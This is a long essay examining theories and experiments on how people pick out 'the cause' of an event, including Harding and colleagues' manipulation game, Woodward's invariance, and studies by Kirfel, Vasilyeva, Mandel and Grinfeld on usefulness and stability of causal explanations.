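If a fire needs both thatch and drought, thatch has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.8, the chance of a drought. The strength of thatch is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the strength of drought is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If either cause is enough on its own, neither was necessary and both are sufficient, so the strength of each is its frequency.

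| Structure | Cause | Score in the manipulation game | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | Thatch | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Both required | Drought | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Either enough | Thatch | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Either enough | Drought | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The gap between thatch and drought is 0.6 under each structure, whichever way it is calculated, because both calculations always reduce algebraically to the difference between the two frequencies. The results of any experiment that asks people to choose between two causes in one of these structures will therefore fit both accounts equally well.

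The two accounts predict different ratings when either cause is enough. On the necessity and sufficiency account, the rating for Alex's coin should depend only on the coin, while on the game's account it should rise if the dice roll he needs is less likely. Kominsky and colleagues tested this case and found that the difficulty of the dice roll made no difference to the coin's rating, as the necessity and sufficiency account predicts. Later data from Morris and colleagues favour the game's account.

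Woodward is impressed by how many results the measure fits, but would like to know why its weights work. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already combined necessity and sufficiency with the weights the other way round, counting necessity when the cause is present and sufficiency when it is absent. For the structures discussed here, Pearl's measure and the game's score both equal ΔP, which is how much more probable the effect is with the cause than without it. So the game gives a practical reason for Pearl's weights. When there are two causes to choose between, the two sets of weights always favor the same one.

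The second explanation, which Woodward credits to the psychologist Patricia Cheng, is that people treat the question as one of causal attribution and guess which cause was probably at work. If a patient has symptoms that either of two diseases would produce, a doctor who knows nothing more should suspect the more common one. Likewise, if either thatch or drought is enough for a fire, and only one was present, the odds that it was drought are 0.64 to 0.04, or 16 to 1.

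This reasoning doesn't directly apply when a fire requires both thatch and drought. Woodward suggests that people might instead ask what would explain the absence of a fire. A lack of either thatch or drought is enough to prevent one. Houses usually lack thatch, so if only one of the two is missing, the odds are again 16 to 1 that it is the thatch. People would then pick thatch as the factor that matters most.

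The weakness of this explanation is that participants don't need to guess, because they know that both causes were present. Woodward replies that the optimal-intervention account is similarly odd, because it also supposes that people judge one occasion by thinking about others. But on that account people have a reason to do so, since nobody can intervene in a fire that has already happened.

### Cases that the accounts get wrong

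Gerstenberg and Icard also showed clips in which E needed both hits to move and the blockers stopped both balls, so E stayed where it was. Stopping either ball was enough to keep E in place. The necessity and sufficiency measure predicts that people will cite the more common event, the stopping of the ball that rarely gets through. The manipulation game predicts the same, since letting that ball through would make a difference 80% of the time and letting the other through only 20%. But participants chose each ball half the time.

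Woodward suggests that the optimal-intervention account might be repaired if people look for the best way to make the same thing happen again, not the best way to prevent it. Someone who wants to keep E from moving can stop either ball, so the goal of prevention gives no reason to prefer one. The table applies both goals to the three cases.

| Case | Best target for repeating the outcome | Best target for preventing it | What people cited |
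|---|---|---|---|
| Both required, both balls get through | the ball that rarely gets through | no difference | the ball that rarely gets through |
| Either enough, both balls get through | no difference | the ball that usually gets through | the ball that usually gets through |
| Both required, blockers stop both balls | no difference | the ball that rarely gets through | no preference |

Neither goal fits all three cases. The repair handles the first and third, but it handles the second only if people switch to prevention. The argument for citing whichever cause is better for one goal and no worse for the other handles the first two cases but wrongly predicts a preference in the third. A defender of the repair would need an independent reason why people think about repeating an outcome in one structure and preventing it in the other.

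The difficulty may lie in explaining why something did not happen. In *Plural Causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) studied explanations that cite several events together and found patterns that existing theories can't explain, particularly when the outcome was negative. They tentatively suggest that people may change several variables together, as a single chunk, when they imagine alternatives. If so, a game in which the listener can change only one variable at a time may be too simple.

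The game's scores also don't depend on what actually happened. Woodward describes an experiment by Quillien and Lucas in which a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins with at least two coloured balls. The chance of a coloured ball is 5% in the first urn, 50% in the second and 95% in the third. When all three balls were coloured, people gave the second urn the highest causal rating. The game also scores it highest, at about 0.9 against 0.5 for each of the others. In another version, the third urn produced a black ball and the player won with the first two. People now rated the first urn above the second, but the game's scores don't change, so the second urn still scores highest.

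Harding and colleagues mention a variant that gives more weight to situations resembling the actual one. For example, each draw might keep its real result with probability 0.7 and otherwise vary as usual. This puts the first urn ahead in the second version, by 0.65 to 0.59. Unfortunately, it also puts the third urn ahead when all three draws are coloured, by 0.35 to 0.29. Quillien and Lucas's model avoids this by using the correlation between a draw and the win, which takes into account how little the third urn varies. Neither this variant nor the correlation removes the wrong prediction about the two stopped balls.

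The accounts disagree more sharply in Woodward's last case, where malnutrition doesn't kill a patient alone but does in combination with any of many infections. Suppose that 30% of people are malnourished, that each of ten infections independently affects 10%, and that a malnourished patient with one infection dies. Changing whether someone is malnourished would alter whether they die 65% of the time. Changing whether they have that particular infection would do so only 12% of the time, because they might be well fed or another infection might kill them anyway. The manipulation game so strongly favours citing malnutrition. The necessity and sufficiency measure narrowly favours the infection, by 0.93 to 0.90, because the infection is rarer than malnutrition.

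Woodward expects coroners to record the infection and public health researchers to blame malnutrition, but knows of no experiments on what most people would say. Even if most people would cite the infection, Woodward thinks there is a good case that they should cite malnutrition, and that the optimal-intervention account can be a reason to change how people select causes. By Harding and colleagues' standard too, a speaker who doesn't know the listener's plans may be following the usual practice when she says that the patient died of pneumonia, and still be giving the worse explanation.

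## Do people cite the cause that is best to act on?

In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel and colleagues gave participants a teammate who was about to act, and varied what she wanted and what she could do. In the experiments on rare and forbidden causes, no one was going to act on the participants' answers.

They introduce the idea with a car whose engine often fails to start. The owner plans to sell the car soon and wants to pay for only one repair. A friend has found worn spark plugs and a damaged timing belt, each of which would cost about $300 to repair. The spark plugs often keep the engine from starting, and the belt rarely does. If a mechanic asks why the engine failed, the full answer would mention both, but the owner would do better to mention only the spark plugs, so that the mechanic repairs the part that causes most of the trouble.

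### A game with two switches

The 590 participants played a game show in teams of two. In each round, a blue switch had an 80% chance of turning on and an orange switch had a 20% chance. Under one rule the score changed only if both switches turned on, and under the other a single switch was enough. The change was a point won for some participants and a point lost for others.

Players could intervene on one switch before a round, in one of three ways. A "hard" intervention turned the switch on if there was a point to win, or off if there was a point to lose. A "soft" one raised or lowered the switch's chance of turning on by 20 percentage points. A "fixed" one set that chance to 90% or 10%, regardless of its previous value. The two rules, two goals and three kinds of intervention made twelve conditions. Each participant played under both rules but had only one goal and one kind of intervention,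 which made six groups of about 98 people.

Participants first chose which switch they would act on themselves, or said that both were equally good. They then learned about a teammate who knew the rule and what her intervention would do, but not how often each switch turned on. In the next round, both switches turned on and the team won or lost a point. Before choosing a switch, the teammate asked why. Participants could answer that it was because the blue switch turned on or because the orange one did, or they could say that both explanations were equally good.

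The table gives the percentage chance of a good result, meaning that the team wins a point or avoids losing one. In each cell, the first number is for acting on the orange switch and the second for the blue one.

| Rule and goal | Hard | Soft | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required, win a point | 80 / 20 | 32 / 20 | 72 / 18 |
| Both required, avoid losing one | 100 / 100 | 100 / 88 | 92 / 98 |
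| Either enough, win a point | 100 / 100 | 88 / 100 | 98 / 92 |
| Either enough, avoid losing one | 20 / 80 | 20 / 32 | 18 / 72 |

In the top left cell, a player who turns on the orange switch wins if the blue one turns on by itself, which it does 80% of the time. If she turns on the blue switch instead, she needs the orange one to turn on by itself.

The best switch to act on can depend on whether the intervention is fixed or soft. Suppose the blue switch has an 80% chance of turning on, the orange switch has a 20% chance, and the team loses a point when both turn on. A fixed intervention that sets one switch's chance to 10% works better on blue, because it lowers blue's chance by 70 points and orange's by only 10. The risk of losing the point is then 2% (0.1 × 0.2), compared with 8% (0.1 × 0.8) if the intervention is on orange. A soft intervention that takes 20 points off one switch's chance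 works better on orange, because orange then never turns on. When either switch is enough to win a point, a fixed intervention works better on orange and a soft one works better on blue.

People usually cite the rare cause when an effect requires both causes and the common one when either is enough. In eight of the twelve conditions, that cause is also the best target, so these conditions can't distinguish a speaker who follows this pattern from one who thinks about what her teammate should do. The remaining four can, because the other cause is the better target in two of them and both switches are equally good targets in the other two.

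### What the participants chose

When acting for themselves, participants generally chose the better switch. Their choices correlated at 0.87 with a model in which people are more likely to pick options with greater rewards. Participants had no general preference for the rare switch or the common one.

Kirfel and colleagues modeled explanations with Sumers and colleagues' formula, which weighs usefulness against accuracy. They measured an answer's usefulness by the teammate's chance of a good result if she acts on the switch it names. The best-fitting weights were 0.84 for usefulness and 0.16 for accuracy. For the top left cell, the fitted model predicts that 53% of people will cite the orange switch, 9% will cite the blue one, and 38% will say both explanations are equally good.

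| Model of explanation choices | Correlation with what people chose | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and accuracy | 0.81 | 9 |
| Usefulness alone | 0.61 | 13 |
| Accuracy alone | 0.47 | 14 |

The accuracy-only model makes the same prediction in every condition because it doesn't include the goal or the intervention. Its correlation of 0.47 comes only from how often people chose "equally good". So usefulness, unlike accuracy, can at least partly explain why people named one switch more than the other.

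In every condition, more people chose "equally good" when explaining than when acting. According to the fitted weights, a speaker should prefer naming a switch to saying "equally good" only if acting on that switch gives a chance of a good result more than 38 percentage points higher than acting on the other. Only four of the twelve conditions have a gap that large. In one of them, where either switch could lose the team a point and the intervention was fixed, acting on the blue switch gave a 72% chance of a good result and acting on the orange one gave 18%. The model predicts that about half the participants would cite blue, but the most common answer was "equally good".

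The reversed conditions are a good test of actions but a weak test of explanations. When both switches had to turn on for the team to lose a point and the intervention was fixed, the model predicts that 29% of people will cite blue and 24% will cite orange. In a group of 98, that is a difference of about five people, which could easily arise by chance.

The experiment's best evidence that speakers consider what the listener is trying to do comes from the conditions where both switches are equally good targets. Suppose that the score changes only if both switches turn on and that the intervention is hard. If the teammate wants to win a point, the model predicts that 53% will cite orange. If she wants to avoid losing one, it predicts that 27% will cite each switch. Speakers who only followed the usual pattern would favour orange in both cases. Kirfel and colleagues report that participants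 did not favour either switch when the two were equally good targets.

### Explanation or advice?

Participants chose a switch for themselves before they explained, so some may have just repeated that choice in their explanations. Experimenters could check this by having half the participants explain without choosing first.

The speaker and the listener were also on the same team. Whatever helped Zarah helped the participant, so the experiment can't distinguish people who care about a listener's goals from people who pursue their own. Having the listener play for a different prize could separate the two.

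A deeper problem is that the model assumes the teammate acts on whichever switch the speaker names, so "because the orange switch turned on" has the same effect as "choose the orange switch". But the literal meaning of the answer gives Zarah no reason to choose orange. She knows the rule and has seen both switches turn on, so she already knows that both were causes. In Harding and colleagues' model, an answer that rules out none of the listener's possibilities leaves her beliefs unchanged, so either answer would be no more useful to her than silence. If the answer helps her, she must be treating it as a hint or drawing a conclusion from the speaker's choice of words.

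People can draw such conclusions, as Suzy's flatmate did about her weaker exam subject. If Zarah knows that people cite the rare cause when an effect requires both a rare and a common one, she can infer from "because the orange switch turned on" that the orange switch rarely turns on, and then work out which switch to choose.

In the top left cell, it doesn't matter whether the listener takes the answer as a hint or as a clue, because she should choose orange either way. It matters in the reversed condition, where she wants to avoid losing a point. If she takes "orange" as a hint, she acts on the orange switch and has a 92% chance of keeping the point. If she takes it as a clue that orange is rare, she acts on the blue switch and has a 98% chance. So the most helpful answer is "blue" for a listener who takes hints and "orange" for a listener who reasons from clues. A speaker who cites the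 rare cause out of habit would give the second listener the more helpful answer, although it is the less useful one in Kirfel and colleagues' model. Researchers could find out which kind of listener people tend to be by showing the answers to real listeners and recording which switch they choose.

Participants also couldn't answer "because both switches turned on", which is the complete answer, or "because the orange switch turned on, which it rarely does", which would have told Zarah what she didn't know. Those who wanted to give one of these answers may have settled for "equally good". The model gives "equally good" an accuracy of 1 and either answer that names a switch an accuracy of 0, even though those answers are true, since both switches were causes. The accuracy score is therefore closer to a measure of reluctance to single out one of two causes, and the experiment doesn't measure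 how people weigh truth against usefulness.

Many participants may have meant "equally good" literally. If so, they judged two explanations equally good even though one could lead their teammate to a much better choice. This is some evidence against the claim that an explanation is good to the extent that it improves the listener's decision, though the experiment otherwise supports the link between explaining and acting.

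The experiment suggests that speakers lean towards citing the cause their listener should act on, especially when the choice matters a lot. *Empathy in Explanation* (2025) cites it as showing that good explanations help listeners make good interventions, but the experiment can't support that claim because it recorded which explanations speakers chose, not what listeners did with them.

### Judging causes for one's own use

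People might also favour good targets for intervention when they have no listener. According to *Looking back to plan ahead* (2025), by Morris and colleagues, judging what caused particular past events helps people find effective ways to bring about similar events in the future. Suppose a company judges that a product sold well more because of a viral advertising campaign than because of a celebrity's endorsement. One such judgement is a poor guide to the next launch, but the judgements from many launches can together help the company decide where to spend its money.

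The two switches illustrate how this might work. Suppose a player doesn't know how often each switch turns on, and she watches 100 rounds in which winning a point requires both. The orange switch turns on in about 20 rounds, and the blue one is also on in about 16 of these, so the orange switch helps to cause a win 80% of the times it turns on. The blue switch turns on in about 80 rounds and helps to cause a win in the same 16, or 20% of the time. Her chances of winning are also 80% if she turns on the orange switch by hand and 20% if she turns on the blue one. She has estimated these chances without intervening or working out probabilities for combinations of switches.

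If either switch is enough to win, she can count a switch as a cause only when the team would not have won without it. The orange switch then counts as a cause in 20% of the rounds when it turns on, and the blue switch in 80%. Here the tally measures how much higher her chance of winning is with the switch on than with it off.

This proposal explains why people care whether a cause was necessary on a particular occasion, and why they favour rare causes that combine with common ones. Morris and colleagues argue that these tendencies, along with people's focus on what actually happened rather than what might have happened, make causal judgement well suited to this kind of approximate planning.

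The tally is only approximate because it leaves out the goal and the kind of intervention. A player who relied on it would always choose orange when an effect requires both switches, and blue when either is enough. According to the game's table of chances, this choice is best or tied for best in ten of the twelve conditions. In the two reversed conditions, it lowers her chance of a good result by six percentage points. The average loss over all twelve is only one point, so the effort of calculating the best target each time would be hard to justify.

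Most results from the switch game are weak evidence that speakers think about the listener's particular choice, because someone who consulted only a private tally would give the same answers in most conditions. But in the condition where turning off either switch was certain to save the point, a private tally would lead people to favour orange, and Kirfel and colleagues' participants favoured neither switch. So a habit of judging causes for one's own use may explain much of what people cite, with speakers adjusting somewhat for the listener's goal when it is obvious.

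### Do useful explanations seem better?

Speakers could choose useful explanations even if nobody thought those explanations were better. In *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) tested whether people rate an explanation more highly when it helps with a task they are about to do.

In their first experiment, 412 participants read about invented creatures and objects, such as the glenta, a microorganism that rises to the ocean's surface during the day. Light-seeking receptors control its movement, and rising helps it replenish its oxygen. Participants rated an explanation of why one particular glenta rises, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). The explanation cited its kind ("because it's a glenta, and glentas rise"), the mechanism (the receptors), or the function (the oxygen). Everyone had read the same facts,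 and they were asked to rate how good the explanation was, not whether it was true.

All the groups expected to guess whether a new organism or object shared the feature, but one group expected to learn whether it was of the same kind, another whether it had the same internal parts and processes, and another whether it had the same needs or purpose. The table gives the average ratings.

| Explanation cites | Will learn its kind | Will learn its mechanism | Will learn its function |
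|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 4.03 | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Mechanism | 7.46 | 7.44 | 6.64 |
| Function | 7.27 | 6.57 | 7.49 |

Each explanation scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher with the matching task than it did on average with the other two. But the explanation citing the mechanism did just as well when participants expected to learn about the kind, and scored lower only when they expected to learn about the function. Likewise, the explanation citing the function scored lower when they expected to learn about the mechanism. The task may therefore have lowered the value people placed on the unhelpful explanation more than it raised the value they placed on the helpful one.

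In a second experiment, 496 participants played a museum assistant who had to group the exhibits, find out how they came to have their features, or find out what those features were for. The researchers also specified the contrast in each question, asking, for example, why a refrigerator gets colder when its food is close to spoiling, rather than staying as it was. This ruled out the possibility that the tasks merely led people to interpret the questions differently. The effect appeared again for mechanisms and functions but was not reliable for kinds. The researchers excluded another 317 people who failed a memory check, so the result applies to the more attentive participants.

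The third experiment, with 246 participants, tested whether the tasks only drew attention to certain facts, which then seemed more important. Some participants played a guessing game in which they could reveal one clue about a hidden object, concerning either its mechanism or its function. According to the feedback after each choice, one kind of clue led to a correct guess more than 90% of the time and the other less than 60%. Others played a shopping game that drew attention to mechanisms or to functions without making either useful.

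Participants rated explanations citing a mechanism 7.97 on average after learning that mechanisms were useful clues, compared with 6.78 after learning that functions were. Drawing attention to mechanisms or functions made almost no difference (6.57 and 6.70). But learning that functions were useful did not reliably raise ratings of explanations citing a function. Their average rating was 6.13, well below the 7.17 from people who had played no game. The difference between the effects of usefulness and attention was only marginally significant, and Vasilyeva and colleagues advise caution about it.

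These experiments bear directly on the claim that usefulness makes an explanation good, because participants were judging quality. But they were preparing to make predictions, not to intervene, so the results support this general claim more than the specific claim that good explanations show where to act. Much of participants' judgement also did not depend on the task. Those who expected to learn only an organism's kind still rated the explanation that cited a mechanism more than three points above the one that cited its kind, although only the latter would help them.

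Vasilyeva and colleagues suggest that this stable preference reflects what is useful across the situations people usually face. Harding and colleagues similarly appeal to a listener's general interest in what would change the outcome. Vasilyeva and colleagues' suggestion is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. The results also fit the view that a complete explanation is the same for everyone and that a task affects only which part of it a person wants to hear.

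### What caused it and what would have prevented it

*Counterfactual Thinking and Ascriptions of Cause and Preventability* (Mandel and Lehman, 1996) provides the main evidence against the view that people cite the cause that is best to act on. In three studies, participants read scenarios and said how things might have gone differently, how someone might have prevented the outcome, and what caused it. Their answers to the first two questions mostly matched and focused on things that someone could control. The causes they named were mostly factors that tend to go together with the outcome. In the third study, these causes were unrelated to participants' answers about how things might have gone differently.

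Suppose Tom usually drives home by the main road but one evening takes the coast road for the view, and a drunk driver hits him. Tom's wife may think that he would be unhurt if only he had gone the usual way, but she would probably still say that the drunk driver caused the crash. Tom could have controlled his route, but drunk driving is the factor associated with crashes.

The result counts against Collingwood's principle that the cause, for a given person, is whichever condition they can produce or prevent. By that principle, the cause for Tom should be his choice of road. *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments* (Mandel, 2003) describes a related finding from the 1996 studies. When the experimenters asked readers of a story about a car accident to adopt one person's perspective, the readers tended to imagine that person behaving differently. So people do think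 about what a particular person could control, but they don't call it the cause.

The result is weaker evidence against the idea that people cite good targets for future intervention. Taking the main road would have prevented this crash, but giving up the coast road won't make Tom any safer, since he is as likely to meet a drunk driver on either. Getting drunk drivers off the road would prevent many crashes, so the cause people cite is the better target for the future. In the two-cause cases discussed earlier, the difference a factor makes to the probability of the outcome also equals the score in Harding and colleagues' manipulation game. Someone who chose causes by how strongly they correlate with the outcome would often choose the same ones as someone playing that game, provided the connection was causal, unlike the one between barometers and storms.

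Drunk drivers are a good target for the police, but Tom can't do much about them. If he asks why the crash happened because he wants to drive more safely, he needs to hear about something he can change, such as driving past the bars at closing time. Woodward suggested testing whether the difficulty of intervening on a cause affects whether people select it. Mandel and Lehman's results suggest that it may not, since control affected people's thoughts about prevention but not their choice of cause. However, their participants were answering questions about a story, not helping someone decide what to do.

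Judgments of cause and prevention may also be less separate than the 1996 results suggest. In one of the 2003 experiments, 192 students recalled a conflict with a friend, relative or partner. They thought about either what someone could have done differently or what that person had actually done, then rated how far the person had caused the conflict, could have prevented it, was to blame, and was in control. The four ratings were correlated closely enough for Mandel to average them into one. This would fit with people treating a person's power to prevent something as a reason to call that person its cause, although blame could also have influenced all four ratings.

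Overall, students' ratings did not differ between those who thought about what the person had actually done and those who thought about what could have been different. Among students whose conflict was at most a month old, thinking about what the person had actually done led to stronger ratings. So deliberately imagining alternatives seems to add little to how people judge causes. Mandel and Spellman, in *When Possibility Informs Reality*, suggest that it may affect these judgments indirectly, by changing people's beliefs about how likely the alternatives were, and so about whether the supposed cause and its effect occur together.

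Kirfel and colleagues' game and Mandel and Lehman's stories differ in ways that could explain why their results diverge. In the game, the listener had an obvious choice and could change either cause with equal ease. The stories had many factors, some of them beyond anyone's control, and no one was about to act. People may cite what generally makes a difference when they have no particular listener in mind, and shift towards what a listener can use when her choice is plain. In that case, both sets of results would fit Harding and colleagues' account, with the manipulation game as the default. But Kirfel and colleagues' game is weak evidence for such a shift, because its speakers had to name one switch or the other and had no other way to give advice.

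A version of Tom's story could test this. Experimenters could ask people to explain the crash either to Tom, who is planning his drive home, or to a police chief who is planning patrols, and let some of them give separate advice too. If participants who could give advice still favoured causes Tom could control when explaining the crash to him, they would be choosing causes for their usefulness to him. If they instead told him that a drunk driver caused the crash and then advised him to leave work earlier, they would be keeping the cause separate from what he should do about it.

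## Why does explaining one past event help with later ones?

An explanation of the fire in the thatched house helps the neighbour only if the same type-level relations hold in his house. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that their example assumes they do, and that the neighbour and the speaker both know it.

When the neighbour hears "because the roof was thatched", he learns that thatch contributed to one fire, and so that it can contribute to fires in houses like that one. To apply this to his own house, he has to assume that it is similar in the ways that matter, and nothing the speaker said supports that assumption. Suppose the burnt house stood beside a railway, and sparks from passing trains landed on its roof. The thatch would still have been an actual cause of the fire, but a neighbour who lived a mile from the line would have learned little about the danger to his own roof.

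How sure he needs to be that the rule carries over to his house depends on what he stands to lose. Suppose thatch is harmless there if the rule doesn't carry over. In a new calculation from the earlier payoffs, if keeping a harmless roof is worth +1 and keeping a dangerous one −1, he should replace the roof once he thinks the rule is more than 50% likely to carry over. If keeping a harmless roof is worth +4, he has to be more than 80% sure.

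Hitchcock (2012), in *Portable Causal Dependence*, argues that a central function of claims about actual causes is to highlight patterns of dependence that people can apply to new situations. For example, if Assassin poisons Victim's drink and Backup would otherwise have done it, Victim would have died either way. On this view, it is still worth saying that Assassin caused the death, because few poisoners have a replacement standing by, so stopping the poisoner would usually prevent the death.

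The psychologist Tania Lombrozo independently reached a similar idea. In a 2010 study, Lombrozo found that people were more willing to say that Alice caused some music to start if she threw a ball at the "play" button than if she stopped someone from unplugging the power cord. Hitting the button starts the music in most circumstances, but guarding the cord matters only when somebody is about to pull it out. The study is indirect evidence because the two stories differ in other ways besides how widely the causal relation holds.

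### Relations that hold when conditions change

Woodward calls a causal relation invariant, or stable, to the extent that it still holds when other conditions change. In 2003 he tied invariance to control, arguing that a relation that holds in more conditions is more useful to someone who wants to change things. Later papers applied the idea to particular events (2006) and to general causal relations (2010). For example, a shot through the heart kills in almost any circumstances, while a shot in the leg kills only in some. Similarly, a gene explains a mental disorder better if it has its effect whatever the person's other genes and surroundings.

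A cause can become more or less common without its effect changing. In Woodward's example, Coulomb's law gives the force between two electric charges at a certain distance, however often charges of that size are that far apart. Similarly, a poison that kills most people who swallow it is just as deadly where few people swallow it.

A causal relation can be invariant without being a law of nature, and most useful ones are far from being laws. *Invariance*, a blog post by Woodward, also distinguishes invariance from "projectability", philosophers' older term for whether we can extend a generalisation to new cases. Projectability covers both generalisations that hold in new cases only if the circumstances stay the same and those that still hold when circumstances change.

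A causal relation can be strong on average without being stable across background conditions. Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, describe an illness from which 20% of patients recover untreated. With drug X, 60% recover, whatever their background condition. With drug Y, everyone with one of two background conditions recovers, but only 20% of those with the other do. If the two conditions are equally common, drug Y's overall recovery rate is also 60%.

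Suppose a doctor hears how well the drugs worked at a hospital where every patient had the first condition. Drug Y would look much better than drug X. If all her patients had the second condition and she switched them from X to Y, their recovery rate would fall from 60% to 20%. The results for drug X would not have misled her, since they are the same everywhere.

### Do people prefer stable relations?

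Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, tested whether people care how stable a causal relationship is when its average strength stays the same. In the first of three experiments, 182 participants played scientists on a fictional planet. One task was to find out whether eating yona plants gives zelmos, a lizard-like species, sore antennas. Participants first saw the results of an experiment in which yonas raised the chance of soreness by about 40 percentage points, then a larger experiment in which half the zelmos had drunk salty water and half fresh.

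In a typical stable version, eating yonas raised a zelmo's chance of sore antennas by 36 percentage points with one kind of water and 38 with the other. In the unstable version, it raised the chance by 83 points with salty water and by only 1 with fresh. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that eating yonas causes sore antennas in zelmos, or that it caused them in a zelmo called Timmy. They agreed much less in the unstable version, even though the average effect was slightly larger (42 points against 37). The result was the same whether the statement was about zelmos in general or Timmy, and whether it was about causes or explanations.

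The ratings for Timmy are harder to interpret because participants knew that he had eaten yonas but not which water he had drunk. In the unstable version, yonas would hardly have affected him if he had drunk fresh water, so some participants may have doubted that the claim about him was true.

The second experiment, with 393 participants, tested whether people disliked the unstable relation only because it applied to half the population. The condition that yonas needed in order to work was present in 30%, 50% or 70% of zelmos, while the average effect stayed at about 31 points. Participants still preferred the stable relation, and the strength of this preference did not reliably depend on how common the condition was.

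In the third experiment, 201 participants read about a study in which people who took folate, a B vitamin, for a year ended up with bones twice as dense as those of people given a placebo. In the stable version, folate worked equally well for people with either variant of a certain gene. In the unstable version, it worked only for those with variant A, about half the population. Participants did not know which variant they had. They were more likely to consider taking folate themselves in the stable version, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, but were not reliably more interested in a free brochure or in joining a trial.

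Vasilyeva and colleagues argue that the expected benefit was the same in both versions, so participants must have valued stability for its own sake as a guide to action. But the expected benefit is the same only if each increase in bone density is worth as much as the last. To produce the same average, folate would have to triple the bone density of people with variant A. Someone who would be satisfied with bones twice as dense should prefer a sure doubling to an even chance of tripling or no change, so participants may have been sensibly avoiding a gamble.

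The results are a problem for Harding and colleagues' suggestion that their manipulation game captures the usefulness of invariant relations. The game weights each situation by its probability, so it measures a cause's average effect. If yonas never prevent soreness, they would score about 0.37 in the stable version and 0.42 in the unstable one. The game therefore gives a slightly higher score to the relation that participants were less willing to endorse. To predict the participants' preference, the game would have to assume a listener who dislikes uncertainty about whether an intervention will work in the next case.

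### When the next case differs from the last

Explaining a past event often requires going back through several steps. Grinfeld and colleagues mention a story based on an 1877 court case. A lit match set fire to a cask of rum on a ship, the ship burned, the insurers lost a fortune, and one of their executives killed himself. The match helped cause the suicide, but hardly anyone would cite it as the explanation. If the rum had been stored elsewhere or the insurers had been richer, the match would not have led to a death.

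In *Explanations in Causal Chains*, Nagel and Stephan (2016) tested whether people accept a distant cause as an explanation only if the chain would hold in other cases. Participants (106 in the first of two experiments) learned about a single example of an unfamiliar kind of thing, such as one fish or one machine, in which event A always led to B and B always led to C. They judged A to be crucial for C, but less so after learning that A failed to produce C in other examples of the same kind.

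Nothing about the first fish had changed, so this result seems to support the idea that people judge one event partly by what they could apply to other events. But Vasilyeva and colleagues point out that the chain's failures also made A a weaker cause on average, and that the phrase "crucial for" may have led participants to think about whether A was necessary. The failures could also have made participants suspect that something else contributed to C in the first fish. So the study is better evidence that people use other cases when they judge a distant cause than that they care about stability in particular.

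Grinfeld and colleagues' experiments separate these possibilities more clearly. In the first, 102 participants watched a player throw a dart that determined whether a computer would roll one, two or three dice. The player won if the total was at least six, which has a probability of 1/6 with one die, 26/36 with two and 206/216 with three. When the total was exactly six, participants rated the player as more of a cause of the win, and more responsible for it, if the dart had earned more dice. But in this game, a throw that could win with more dice results also had a higher chance of winning.

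To separate the two, the researchers told participants about football players who scored from free kicks at the same rate. Some curled the ball around the defensive wall, and others shot straight at it and relied on the defenders moving. Participants gave the players who curled the ball more responsibility for a goal, though in one of the three versions the difference could have been due to chance. Participants may also have thought that curling the ball takes more skill.

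The last two experiments used a test for job applicants with questions on either algorithms or cryptography. A computer chose the topic after the applicants had studied. The table gives an applicant's chance of passing.

| Preparation | Algorithms chosen | Cryptography chosen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days on both topics | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 days on cryptography only | 30% | 70% | 50% |
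| 5 days on both topics | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 days on cryptography only | 30% | 90% | 60% |

The computer chose cryptography. In the third experiment, 20 students rated how responsible each successful applicant was for passing, on a scale up to 100. Applicants who had studied both topics averaged 70, and those who had studied only cryptography averaged 53. The fourth experiment, with 60 students, found the same order for responsibility. But half the students instead rated how far an applicant's studying had caused the result, and they gave 76 to studying cryptography alone and 64 to studying both topics.

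Grinfeld and colleagues explain this by saying that the students judged responsibility by what the applicant knew when deciding how to prepare, but judged causes by what they themselves knew had happened. Because cryptography came up, studying only cryptography had raised the chance of passing twice as much as dividing the time had. Similarly, when a claim specified that the zelmos had drunk salty water, Vasilyeva and colleagues' participants endorsed it more strongly if yonas worked only with salty water than if yonas worked moderately well with either kind of water.

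People don't always rate a cause more highly for being stable, that is, for having much the same effect in other circumstances. When they know the circumstances of the past event, they can judge the cause by how much difference it made there. Stability matters more when they don't know the circumstances, and a listener planning for the future usually doesn't know what they will be. "She passed because she spent all her time on cryptography" may be an excellent explanation of one applicant's success, but next year's applicants would gain nothing on average by copying her, since they can't know which topic will come up.

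### The same law in two districts

Even when the same causal relation holds everywhere, the best thing to change can differ from place to place. Suppose, as before, that a house burns only if it has a thatched roof and there is a drought, and that a fifth of houses are thatched. Droughts occur in four summers out of five in a dry district, but in only one out of ten in a wet district. The table repeats the manipulation game's scores for the dry district and adds scores for the wet district.

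| District | Chance of drought | Score for thatch | Score for drought | Better target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | thatch |
| Wet | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | drought |

The causal law is the same in both districts. A thatched house moved from one to the other would still burn in a drought and survive a wet summer. But a speaker who follows the game should explain a fire in the dry district by the thatch and an identical fire in the wet district by the drought.

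Woodward describes this as a difference between two goals. Local frequencies matter a great deal to someone who wants to know which cause is best to act on in situations like the present one, but less to someone who wants to know how far a causal relation carries over to places where the causes are more or less common. Woodward suggests that people have different kinds of causal judgement for these purposes. One kind corresponds to the psychologist Patricia Cheng's measure of how likely a cause is to produce its effect where no other cause is present. This measure doesn't depend on how common the cause is, and people's answers follow it when researchers ask about that likelihood. When researchers ask which of several factors caused an event, the answers vary with how common the factors are.

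Psychologists who measure "robustness" often overlook this distinction. They calculate how likely the effect is when someone introduces the cause, averaged over everything else that might vary. By this measure, thatch is robust in the dry district but not in the wet one. Woodward's own notion of a robust cause concerns the range of conditions in which the cause would work, not how often those conditions occur.

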